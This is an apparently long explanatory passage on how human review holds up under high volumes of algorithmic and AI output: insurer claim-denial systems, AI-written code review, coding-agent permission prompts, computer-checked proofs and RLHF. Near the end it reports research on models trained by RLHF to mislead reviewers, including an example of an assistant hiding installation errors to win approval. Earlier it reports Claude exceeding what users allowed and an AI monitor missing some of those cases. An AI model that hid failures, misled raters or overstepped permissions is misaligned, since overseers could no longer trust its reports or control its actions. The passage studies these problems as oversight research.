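In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described how Cigna, one of the largest US insurers, handled this requirement. Cigna had a list, called PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis), of the tests and procedures it accepted for particular illnesses. An algorithm compared each claim with the list and flagged mismatches. Medical directors then signed the denials in batches. Former employees said the directors saw no patient records. "We literally click and submit," said one former Cigna doctor, who added that 50 claims took ten seconds.

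Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One medical director, Cheryl Dopke, denied 121,000 in January and February.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It also said the reviews happen after treatment, so they don't stop anyone from getting care. It did not answer detailed questions about the numbers. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive, rejected the explanation about faster payment because Cigna had been paying these claims before the system existed.

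Alan Muney, the former paediatrician who led the team that created the list, said it identified claims that Cigna had a right to deny, and that reviewing each one by hand would be an "administrative hassle". But the list was wrong about Nick van Terheyden, whose doctor had ordered a $350 blood test for bone pain. The test confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay and, on appeal, said that his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read the record and found the test justified. One case among hundreds of thousands can't show how often the list was wrong, but this one shows that reading the file could change the decision.

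### The time sum and who sets it

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. That is less than a third of what one full-time doctor works in two months, about 330 hours. Longer reviews would need many more doctors:

| Time per claim | Total hours | Full-time doctors needed for two months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 seconds | 100 | 0.3 |
| 1 minute | 5,000 | 15 |
| 3 minutes | 15,000 | 46 |
| 10 minutes | 50,000 | 152 |

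The 1.2 seconds is an average from Cigna's documents, and somebody might question how Cigna measured it. Dopke's total gives a separate check. If she had spent every working hour of those two months on PxDx claims, she would have had just under ten seconds for each, which is too little time for anyone to read a medical record.

The doctors had little control over this. Cigna decided how many claims to send them and whether to include the file, and it sent them a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had cleared.

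Cigna's own figures show why it wanted the reviews short. In 2014 it considered adding a test of the nervous system to the list, expecting to refuse about 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal. Former executives said that an ordinary denial, in which a nurse and a doctor look at the claim, could cost a few hundred dollars. At $200 each, reviewing those claims properly would have cost about $3.6 million, more than the savings, so refusing them made financial sense only if nobody really reviewed them. Cigna acknowledged in a presentation that the change would "create a negative customer experience", and it added the test.

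A longer review can cost an insurer more, both for the doctor's time and for each claim the doctor decides to pay. Hospitals also rush doctors, but a hospital whose doctor misses an overdose has an injured patient and possibly a lawsuit, while an insurer saves money when its doctor misses an error in a denial.

### What the nH Predict lawsuits allege

The second system, nH Predict, deals with patients who are still receiving care. It is a tool of naviHealth, a company that UnitedHealth bought in 2020 and that manages care after hospital stays for UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage members. Medicare is the federal health insurance programme for older people, and private companies run the Medicare Advantage version. nH Predict compares a patient with a database of about six million others and estimates, among other things, how long the patient will need to stay in a nursing facility.

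The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle in 2022, at 91. Wendell Potter, a former Cigna executive who now criticises the industry, writes in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (2026) that UnitedHealth covered about 19 days of rehabilitation and that Lokken's family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The table compares the plaintiffs' main allegations, from the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), with the company's answers and the court's decisions.

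| Plaintiffs allege | UnitedHealth answers | Court's position |
|---|---|---|
| The tool replaces doctors in deciding coverage | Only medical directors deny care, and they don't rely on the tool | Left for later |
| Staff had to keep stays within 1% of the predicted days, and the company disciplined or dismissed those who deviated | Denied | No finding, but the company must produce pay, evaluation and disciplinary records |
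| Appeals reverse over 90% of denials | Denied | No finding |

In its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), UnitedHealth Group describes about 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and other licensed professionals, and about 122 medical directors. The company says coordinators may approve care but not deny it, and that they refer doubtful cases to a medical director, who reviews each patient's clinical information individually. It says coordinators use nH Predict to plan discharges and to help set dates for reviewing whether a stay is still necessary.

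Using the tool to schedule reviews gives it some influence over coverage, even on the company's own account. A patient whose review falls on day 15 can lose coverage ten days earlier than one whose review falls on day 25. UnitedHealth adds that the coordinator is responsible for the schedule and uses clinical judgement. A target like the alleged one would put pressure on that judgement. One per cent of a 20-day stay is about five hours, so the target could only sensibly apply to an average over many patients, but a coordinator whose average was too high would know to lower it.

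The company's denials would still pass through a doctor, so the plaintiffs have to show that the doctor's decision was already made by the time the case arrived. According to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), a Senate investigation found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase is evidence that practice changed, but naviHealth's staff and procedures came with its software, so the rate alone isn't enough to determine which of them caused it.

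### Where the cases stand

No court has yet decided whether Cigna's or UnitedHealth's doctors reviewed insurance claims properly. In the UnitedHealth case, the judge dismissed most of the legal claims in February 2025 because federal Medicare law overrides them. The judge let two contract claims proceed because the company's plan documents had promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The case now concerns whether the company kept its promise of a human check.

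In March 2026 the court ordered the company to hand over documents on how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors, and records of its internal AI review board. The company did not have to hand over the source code or the underlying data. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for the plaintiffs to ask the court to certify a class, and December 2027 for the case to be ready for trial. Those dates may now be later, since the court moved one deadline in a subsequent *Scheduling Order* (2026) and told the parties to propose extensions for others. UnitedHealth Group repeated its denials in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026). Humana, another insurer that used naviHealth, faces a similar suit.

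The Hospitalist reports that the Cigna plaintiffs in California accuse the company of breaking a state rule that requires a "thorough, fair, and objective" review. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that the judge found that some claims came too late and that three plaintiffs had no standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment. Two other plaintiffs are continuing. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), which both sides signed in August, proposed 29 October for the class certification brief; trial was set for November 2027. A parallel case is under way in Connecticut.

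### What appeals leave out

Appeals do correct errors, and insurers can point out that any patient may file one, but few patients do. Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. Even if all those appeals succeeded, the company would keep 95% of the savings.

Potter reports that in 2023 Medicare Advantage insurers denied 3.2 million requests for approval before treatment. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of the denials, and more than 80% of those appeals succeeded. Roughly 307,000 denials, about 10% of the total, were therefore overturned, and 2.8 million were never appealed.

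The number of wrong denials could be anywhere from 307,000, if every denial that nobody appealed was sound, to about 2.6 million of the 3.2 million, if those denials were wrong as often as the appealed ones. The true number is probably in between, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case. Some appeals also succeed because the doctor sends records that the insurer did not have the first time, in which case the process failed but the reviewer may not have.

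The complaint's claim that nH Predict has a "90% error rate" has this problem, because it treats the share of challenged denials that were reversed as the share of all outputs that are wrong. The complaint also says only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, but its footnote cites a study of plans sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces, a different kind of insurance. The 12% figure for Medicare Advantage is about sixty times higher. Both figures are low enough for an insurer to see few of its mistakes.

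An appeal also takes time. Van Terheyden, himself a doctor, was disputing a bill for a test he had already had. While an appeal is pending, a patient in a nursing facility has to pay for each further day or leave.

### Laws that require a real decision

The California legislature responded in 2024 by passing the Physicians Make Decisions Act, which took effect in January 2025. The act applies to AI, algorithms and other software tools, so it covers a simple matching list like PxDx. Only a licensed doctor or another qualified professional may deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity, and they must first consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances. A tool may not base its output solely on data about groups of patients, and regulators may inspect it.

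Other states followed in 2025. Arizona requires a medical director to review each denial individually and to use independent judgement, without relying solely on anybody else's recommendation. Nebraska forbids insurers to use AI as the sole basis for a denial, and Texas forbids the use of automated systems to make one, even in part. Federal guidance from 2024 lets Medicare Advantage insurers consult a predicted length of stay but not end coverage based on that prediction alone.

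These laws improve on a bare signature requirement because they say what the doctor must consider. A doctor who signs 50 denials in ten seconds has plainly not considered 50 patients' histories. The laws are weaker on proof. California sets deadlines for insurers' decisions but no minimum review time, and a rule against relying "solely" on software is hard to enforce when doctors can say they also used their own judgement. State insurance laws also generally do not apply to employers who pay their workers' claims themselves, an arrangement that covers most Americans with insurance through a job.

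### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, has rarely required approval in advance. In 2023 it handled fewer than 400,000 such requests, compared with nearly 50 million in Medicare Advantage. In January 2026 it began a six-year pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in six states. Technology companies use AI and other tools to screen requests for selected services that Medicare considers prone to waste, such as skin substitutes and knee arthroscopy for arthritis. Licensed clinicians must make every final decision to refuse a request. A provider may resubmit a refused request, or skip the request and have the claim reviewed before payment.

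Under WISeR, Medicare pays the companies a share of the spending that their reviews avert, adjusted for quality. This is defensible because Medicare does pay for useless procedures, and a company on a flat fee would have little reason to find them. But it also creates the incentive that shaped PxDx. The company that employs the clinician earns more when the clinician refuses, and it decides how many cases the clinician sees in an hour. The savings are not evidence that the clinicians' check works, because a wrongful refusal reduces spending as much as a justified one.

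### Telling a quick review from none

A doctor's review of a claim should be judged by whether anything in the patient's file could have changed the decision and, if so, whether the doctor opened the file. Speed alone does not show whether the review was sound, because a doctor can reject a duplicate claim in seconds and reading the file would not change the answer. Insurers' computer systems can record whether a doctor opened the file.

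A second sign is how often doctors overrule the software. If they approve none of 100,000 flagged claims, either the software makes no mistakes or the doctors are not looking for them. An investigator could find out which by planting claims that the insurer ought to pay, just as a hospital could plant errors in AI drafts to test its doctors. For nH Predict, an investigator could check whether coverage ended on the predicted date more often when reviewers had seen the prediction than when they had not. Doctors need to open the file to catch mistakes, but they may still defer to wrong advice after reading it, as the mammography experiment found.

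The most direct way to measure the share of denials that were wrong is to have independent doctors re-examine a random sample, including denials that nobody appealed. A sample of 400 would estimate that share to within about five percentage points. At ten minutes each, the reviews would take about 67 hours, a third less than Cigna's doctors took to sign the 300,000 denials.

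## Reviewing AI-written code and proofs as volume grows

An insurer can gain when its doctors miss a mistake, but software developers rarely gain from missing one, because their own team has to repair it. They can also run the program to see what it does. Code review therefore shows how a large volume of AI output affects human checking when most other conditions are favourable.

Developers usually change a shared program by editing a separate copy and submitting the change as a pull request, which displays every line added or removed. Automated tests run on the change, and a colleague reads it, comments and asks for corrections. Once the colleague approves, the developer merges the change into the shared program. Where a team requires that approval, no change reaches users without it.

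Code review was once much slower and more formal. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian et al., 2026) describes the inspections that Michael Fagan introduced in 1976, in which a moderator led a small group through the code with a checklist. Fagan reported that in some cases inspections found up to 80% of errors before testing. Teams later dropped the meetings, partly because studies in the 1990s found that reviewers caught most defects while preparing alone. In pull requests, which became popular after GitHub launched in 2008, reviewers still read the code but skip most of the formal procedure.

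### More changes and longer ones

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026). *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that over one year the number of changes per developer at Meta rose by 51% and the lines in each change by 105.9%, which is about three times as many lines per developer. AI agents accounted for over 80% of the growth in the number of changes. Meanwhile, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

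*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) finds that, across many projects, changes written by AI agents merged faster than other changes in every month. They were also less likely to get any review, although the gap in review was shrinking. A quick merge can mean that the change was easy or that nobody checked it carefully, and merge records can't distinguish the two. Bodkin and colleagues found a similar pattern in leading open-source AI projects, where output rose and reviewers left fewer comments per line.

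For the depth of review, the best evidence is what reviewers say about their own work. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 more. Those who had reviewed code before AI tools arrived said how often they now met various problems:

| Problem | More often than before | Less often than before |
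|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 60% | 13% |
| I reviewed less thoroughly than I wanted | 47% | 19% |
| The author could not explain the change | 49% | 26% |
| I felt pressure to review faster | 42% | 13% |
| The code was subtly wrong | 40% | 26% |
| The change lacked evidence of testing | 34% | 34% |
| The description lacked needed context | 20% | 47% |

AI has helped in some ways, since it writes the descriptions that authors used to skip. But one interviewee said of hurried authors that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Another described an AI-written fix that solved the reported problem but broke how almost everyone viewed their mail, which the team noticed only after merging it. Only about 9% of the invited developers took part, and those fed up with reviewing may have been more likely to respond, so the percentages could overstate the problems.

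Whether more defects reach users is harder to establish. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports four serious incidents on Amazon's retail site in a single week in March 2026. According to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, internal documents mentioned a "trend of incidents" linked to AI-assisted changes. Amazon replied that only one incident directly involved AI tools, and that in this case an engineer had followed inaccurate advice an agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. If Amazon is right, that incident was strictly a failure of tool AI, because the system advised and a person acted. The company responded by having senior engineers review AI-assisted changes, which adds work for the engineers with the least time to spare.

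### The capacity condition

Under Naito's condition, reviewers can keep up only while the number of outputs times the minutes needed to review each one is no more than the reviewer minutes available. Suppose a team of ten submits 100 changes a week and each takes 15 minutes to review, or 25 hours in all. After a year of growth like Meta's, if reading time grew in proportion to the length of the changes, the team would have 151 changes a week at 31 minutes each, or 78 hours. The median developer surveyed by Newman and colleagues spent six to ten hours a week on review, so ten such developers would have 60 to 100 hours and could just about cope. After a second year of the same growth, they would need about 240 hours. If they still had 80, each change would get a third of the time it needed.

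Reading time may not double when a change doubles in length, since some AI-written code is repetitive. But Naito points out that the minutes spent on each output include more than judging whether it is correct. A reviewer must first decide what kind of output it is, and afterwards act on the verdict. More accurate AI shortens neither step. Developers used to save time on the first step by reading a trusted colleague's work less closely. One interviewee told Newman and colleagues that every change now needs the scrutiny they would give an intern's work, because they can't tell how much of it the author has read.

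### Permission requests

Coding agents also request approval while they work. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, can run commands on a developer's computer, and in manual mode it pauses for approval first. A bad command can delete files or publish a password, so the developer has to catch it before it runs.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission requests. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97%. As with overridden drug alerts, the high rate alone is little evidence of careless review, because most requests are harmless. But users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude proposed before starting work. A plan comes up once per task and concerns what the user wants, while permission requests can arrive by the hundred.

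Anthropic then measured how often people catch dangerous commands. It had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for what they thought was an ordinary coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check, a separate AI model that judges each command, blocked 89% of the same commands.

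| | Automated check blocked | Automated check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that got past the machine. Together, the testers and the machine would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the machine alone.

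The testers had no project of their own to protect, so they may have read less carefully than a developer who could lose a production database. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because its customers get more done when Claude doesn't stop to ask. Its data from real use show a similar pattern but are weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not clearly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

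On 14 August 2026 Anthropic began making the automated check the default. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That is sensible if the review resembles reading a plan, but the experiment gives little reason to rely on a review that is just one more click.

Amazon's security staff had reached a similar view by June. Eric Brandwine, a vice-president and distinguished engineer at Amazon Security, told the technology news site The Register that people who repeatedly approve agents' actions start well but "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing* (2026) reports that he compared them to nurses who grow used to false alarms. He offered no measurements, but Anthropic's testers got worse in the same way within a single session.

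### Who pays for a skipped check

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that the cost of automating a task falls quickly as computing gets cheaper, while the cost of verifying the result barely falls because it depends on human time. The gap between what agents can do and what people can afford to check therefore widens. They argue that a firm then gains by using unverified output, because it keeps the benefit while other people bear part of the harm. The insurers' incentive is one example of this.

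A simple calculation shows when it applies. Each review prevents, on average,

error rate × catch rate × loss per error,

and it is worth doing if that exceeds its cost. Suppose a review costs $30, 2% of changes contain a harmful error, reviewers catch half of those, and each error costs the firm $1,000 and its customers $9,000. A review then saves the firm $10 and everyone together $100. The firm skips it, although society would want it done.

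As changes become cheaper to write, review makes up more of the total cost. If writing a change used to cost $200, review was 13% of the total. If an AI writes it for $2, the same review is 94%. By Branwen's argument about slow steps, anyone looking for savings would then look at review first.

The catch rate matters as much as the incentive. If it were 13.6%, as it was for Anthropic's testers, the same review would prevent about $27 of harm in total, less than it costs. The firm would then have no financial reason to do that review even if it had to pay for all the damage. Full liability might lead it to look for a better check, and Catalini and colleagues want liability rules that charge firms for the harm they pass on.

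The assumption that others bear the harm fits some software better than others. Amazon lost orders when its site went down, so it had a strong reason to add reviewers. A flaw that leaks customers' data, or one in a free library used by thousands of companies, mostly hurts people who had no say in the review.

They also expect the supply of good reviewers to shrink, because people learn to check work by first doing it, and AI is taking over beginners' tasks. They cite a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, though other causes may have contributed. Newman and colleagues report a further sign from one company, where 62% of developers agreed that review now feels less like mentoring and 19% disagreed.

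The weakest assumption is that verification must always take a lot of effort. It holds for judging whether a product feels right to its users, but in mathematics, part of the checking now takes almost no effort.

### Proofs that a computer can check

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. The next day it withdrew three of them over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reports in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A specialist who spent two days on each manuscript would need about six working years to read them all.

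About 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check, according to *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) on the Xena Project, a blog on computer-checked mathematics. In Lean, a proof assistant, a mathematician or an AI writes the theorem and every step of the proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel tests whether each step follows from the ones before. A sign error in a step would make the check fail, and neither fatigue nor a fluent explanation affects the result. The length of the proof hardly matters to the human reader, who doesn't have to read it.

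People still have to check the statement being proved. Suppose someone wants to prove Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, but mistakenly defines a prime as any number greater than 1 that is divisible by itself. Every number greater than 1 meets that definition, so the "theorem" has a one-line proof, because any even number greater than 2 is 2 plus another number greater than 1. Lean's kernel rightly accepts the proof, but the result isn't Goldbach's conjecture. A reader must therefore check the definitions and the final statement, confirm that the manuscript's English matches them, and make sure that the code adds no unproved assumptions, which Lean can list automatically.

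If this takes two hours per manuscript, reviewing the roughly 325 with proof code takes about 80 working days instead of 650. The other 397 still need a full reading, so total review time falls by about 40%. People also have to decide which results are new and worth having, which a kernel can't determine.

Some of this carries over to software. *AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents* (Mzekandaba, 2026) describes a product that Amazon's cloud business launched in December 2026, which uses automated reasoning to keep agents within set rules. Matt Garman, the cloud business's chief executive, said the product is needed because errors compound. An agent that goes wrong in 0.1% of steps has only about a 37% chance of completing 1,000 steps without a mistake (he said 35%). A mathematical guarantee is only as good as the rules behind it, so a company still has to write rules that cover what could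 go wrong.

Most programs have no complete statement of what they should do, so there is nothing to prove them correct against. Tests partly make up for this, but an AI that misunderstands the task can write tests that repeat the misunderstanding. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 56% of developers said they now spend more effort verifying that a change addresses the right problem, and 15% disagreed. Mathematicians face a similar question when they check whether a formal statement expresses the intended claim.

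### AI reviewers and review by risk

The most common response to the shortage of reviewers is to use AI for reviewing too. At the same company, 82% of developers had done so, and most said that it made their reviews better and faster. Yet those who used it reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who did not, probably because overloaded people are the most likely to seek help. Over half said that AI comments missed important issues at least half the time. Kamalı and colleagues cite a finding that reviewers with AI help report more minor problems but do not report a greater number of serious ones.

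Catalini and colleagues object that an AI checking an AI creates false confidence, because both have the same blind spots. Anthropic's experiment does not test this well, because people planted the commands. A better test is a set of 52 real cases in which Claude did more than its user had allowed. The automated check, itself a Claude model, missed 17% of them, though with so few cases the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. In one, a user had asked Claude to "clean up" a pull request, and the check treated that as permission to overwrite its history.

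The check receives the user's request and the agent's attempted action but none of the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use them to steer it into a bad decision. Withholding the explanations would help human reviewers too. Yudkowsky's worry about reports chosen for their effect on the reader applies much less when the reader never gets the report.

Naito objects to proposals to use AI reviewers because someone must then verify the reviewer. This is a good objection when nobody knows the reviewer's error rate. It is less convincing once a company has measured that rate by planting errors in the work it reviews, because people can then check a sample of its decisions instead of all of them.

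Meta's RADAR system gives each code change a risk score based on how likely it is to cause an incident. A low-risk change can go live without a human reader if it also passes fixed rules and an AI review, and a person reviews everything else. Adams and colleagues report that RADAR had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and released more than 331,000. Developers had to undo its changes a third as often as others, and those changes caused incidents at one fiftieth of the rate. RADAR's changes should do better anyway, because it selects ones that look safe, and the researchers say the comparison is not a causal estimate.

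The case for sorting changes by risk doesn't depend on that comparison. Adams and colleagues give an example in which flagging the riskiest 10% of changes covers 60% of those that cause incidents. Suppose a team has time either to skim every change and catch 20% of the harmful ones, or to read the flagged 10% properly and catch 60% of the harmful ones among them. Reading the flagged changes catches 36% of all harmful changes. But no human reads the 40% of harmful changes that weren't flagged, so the tests and automated review have to be good.

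Human reviewers can stop serious errors. In a 2026 incident reported by the UK AI Security Institute, a reviewer blocked a harmful change. Sorting changes gives reviewers more time for ones like that.

### Caps on volume

The capacity condition also depends on the number of outputs. Naito's proposal, Flow-by-Flow, limits what enters review without anyone judging its content, since that would use up the time the limit is meant to save. An office would estimate the load of each submission from things it can count, such as the pages, claims and references in a patent application, and admit submissions until the total reached a cap. The rest would follow a slower route, such as a waiting period tied to the submitter's identity. In 2026, the preprint server arXiv set a cruder limit of two papers a month per submitter, at which rate one person would need 30 years to post 722 manuscripts.

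In Naito's simulations, the design keeps the review load within capacity for a median of three years longer than adding reviewers and better tools alone. This advantage disappears in most runs if the design's effect fades within about six years. The results depend on assumed parameters, and Naito presents the design as a way to gain time.

A cap also delays good work along with bad, which is hard to justify where a computer can check the results. Naito excludes such fields, as well as those in which an institution controls its own volume. An open-source project that accepts code from strangers would be a natural place to try the scheme because, unlike a software company, it does not control its own volume.

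Companies use simpler limits. Meta caps the number of changes each automated task may release per day at between 10 and 2,000, depending partly on the task's record of incidents. About 18% of the developers Newman and colleagues asked had seen their teams block changes that were too large or complex. Size limits are easy to evade by splitting one change into five, although five short changes may well be easier to read. The greater obstacle is that companies buy coding agents to produce more, and a cap gives up some of that extra output.

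### Helping the person who checks

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, who criticise the burden on users, want developers to build support for oversight into their systems. Drawing on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, Passi and Singh (2026) argue in *The Oversight Fallacy* that this support must let overseers know what a system can and can't do, see what it is doing, control it, and step in before a small divergence becomes a serious failure. Developers and the organisations that deploy the system share responsibility for providing this support.

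A bare permission request does badly on this list because it shows a command but often not what the command would destroy, and it arrives after the agent has chosen its course. A plan comes earlier, when changing direction is still easy, and is written in terms the user understands. That may be part of the reason users reject plans much more often than permission requests.

Newman and colleagues found that developers valued similar help. Asked to choose the two most useful measures their teams had tried, 27% picked requiring authors to review their own changes before submitting them, and 26% picked more information about what the author intended. Both measures move work back to the person who asked for the code. These findings reflect opinions, and nobody has yet tested whether the measures reduce defects.

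Mitchell and colleagues say that nobody who gains from an approval should give it, but that rule is harder to follow in a software team. Some developers in the interviews said performance reviews count the changes they merge. A reviewer who asks for a rewrite delays a colleague's merge, gets no credit for it, and may soon need that colleague's approval.

Brandwine's alternative at Amazon is to make somebody answerable even when nobody approves each step. Every agent has its own identity, so the log records which person it acted for, and that person remains responsible for what it does. Amazon also limits each agent's permissions to its task and forbids some destructive actions outright. Those limits can stop harm directly, whereas responsibility works only by changing how people behave. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable checked more and showed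 less automation bias. But if the person who launched the agent has no time to read its work, naming them in the log creates another moral crumple zone.

Bodkin and colleagues propose to test whether the people responsible for a piece of work understand it. An independent auditor would pick a finished piece of AI research or code and ask them to explain its design and behaviour without help from AI. If they could not, work on that piece would stop until they could. The audits would cover only a sample, so they would not have to keep pace with the volume. Nobody would know in advance which piece the auditor would choose. No laboratory has published a rule of this kind. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written that he and his colleagues rely on the models more and more, adding, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

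## Language models trained on reviewers' approval

The bugs a reviewer misses in AI-written code usually have nothing to do with that reviewer's habits. This is no longer true if developers train a model on people's approval of its outputs, because training then favours whatever people approve, including errors they don't notice.

The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It starts with a model that already writes fluently:

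1. The model writes two or more responses to the same prompt.
2. A person, called a rater, reads them and picks the better one.
3. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each response a score that predicts raters' choices.
4. Over many rounds, developers adjust the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely.

The reward model is needed because step 4 uses far more ratings than people could supply. Developers usually fit its scores to the formula

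probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

Suppose raters compare two drafts of a child's prescription. The first has the right dose and a note that the recorded weight looks doubtful, while the second has a wrong dose and sounds certain. If 73% of raters prefer the second, the formula scores it one point higher, and step 4 makes drafts like it more common. Nobody enters the correct dose at any step. Developers use approval because they can collect it for any request, whereas most requests have no answer key.

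Approval is often a reasonable substitute, since raters generally prefer correct, clear answers to muddled ones. But they also respond to qualities that have little to do with correctness. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) found that rewarding responses only for their length reproduced most of RLHF's gains over the previous stage of training.

### How training can make an approval worth less

An approval is evidence that an output is good only to the extent that reviewers approve good outputs more often than bad ones. In this illustrative example, training leaves the outputs no better but makes the bad ones more convincing:

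| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs that are good | 50% | 50% |
| Good outputs that reviewers approve | 90% | 90% |
| Bad outputs that reviewers approve | 30% | 54% |
| All outputs that reviewers approve | 60% | 72% |
| Approved outputs that are good | 75% | 62.5% |

Before training, an approval raises the probability that an output is good from 50% to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 75%. After training, an approval raises it only to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.27) = 62.5%. The catch rate falls from 70% to 46%. A developer who tracks only the approval rate would see it rise from 60% to 72% and conclude that the model had improved.

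Real training usually improves the outputs as well. If the share of good outputs rose to 80%, about 11 bad outputs in every 100 would get past the reviewers, compared with 15 before, even though the check was weaker. The harm therefore depends on whether training improves the outputs more than it improves the appearance of the bad ones.

### An experiment and its failed replication

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured both effects in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using human reviewers and two models that are small by today's standards. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 reviewers had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem, and could run it on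 tests they wrote themselves. Reviewers earned more money for correct judgements.

The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One imitated people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other came from Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from two models. The researchers rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that reviewers mostly wrote simple tests.

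Accuracy barely changed in any of the three set-ups, but approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points. Reviewers also approved many more wrong outputs, measured on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training:

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs approved before | Wrong outputs approved after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
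| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained model's wrong answers included more convincing invented statistics and contradicted themselves less. Its wrong programs were harder to read but often passed every test the reviewers wrote. The reviewers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they were not getting lazier. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, accuracy rose and wrong outputs misled people far less often.

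Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, examined the code and found that, in the question-answering task, the software had cut the passages so short during training that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward model received no passage at all. The language model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound convincing.

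Chandna and colleagues used a newer model and gave both it and the reward model the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and they found no sign that the model was gaining reward at the expense of accuracy. They repeated only one of the three set-ups and did not rerun the tests with human reviewers. They also found that the software had cut off about a third of the programming problems.

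Wen and colleagues replied that they had left the information out by design, because real reviewers can't check long documents either. Their paper, however, had not mentioned this and had presented the set-up as standard practice. The criticism removes much of the support for the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading, but it doesn't affect the finding that real people, who did have the passage, accepted more wrong answers from a model trained this way.

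Those people had little chance of reading it, however. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), or roughly 3,750 words, which take about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary speed, and reviewers had only three minutes. Together, the two experiments suggest that the effect of training depends heavily on whether the judge can see what makes an answer wrong.

### Raters who see only part of the situation

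In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out mathematically what RLHF favours when raters have incomplete information. In their main example, an AI assistant installs software on a user's computer, and the rater sees only a log. The assistant can add a command that discards error messages. If the log doesn't mention a package, the rater can't tell whether the assistant never tried to install it or tried, failed and hid the error.

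Suppose a successful installation is worth 10, a reported failure −5, a hidden failure −6 and no attempt 0, and that half of all attempts succeed. Suppose also that the rater thinks a silent log has a 10% chance of hiding a failure, and so values it at −0.6.

| What the assistant does | True average value | Average value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Tries and reports errors | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Tries and hides errors | 2.0 | 4.7 |
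| Does not try | 0 | −0.6 |

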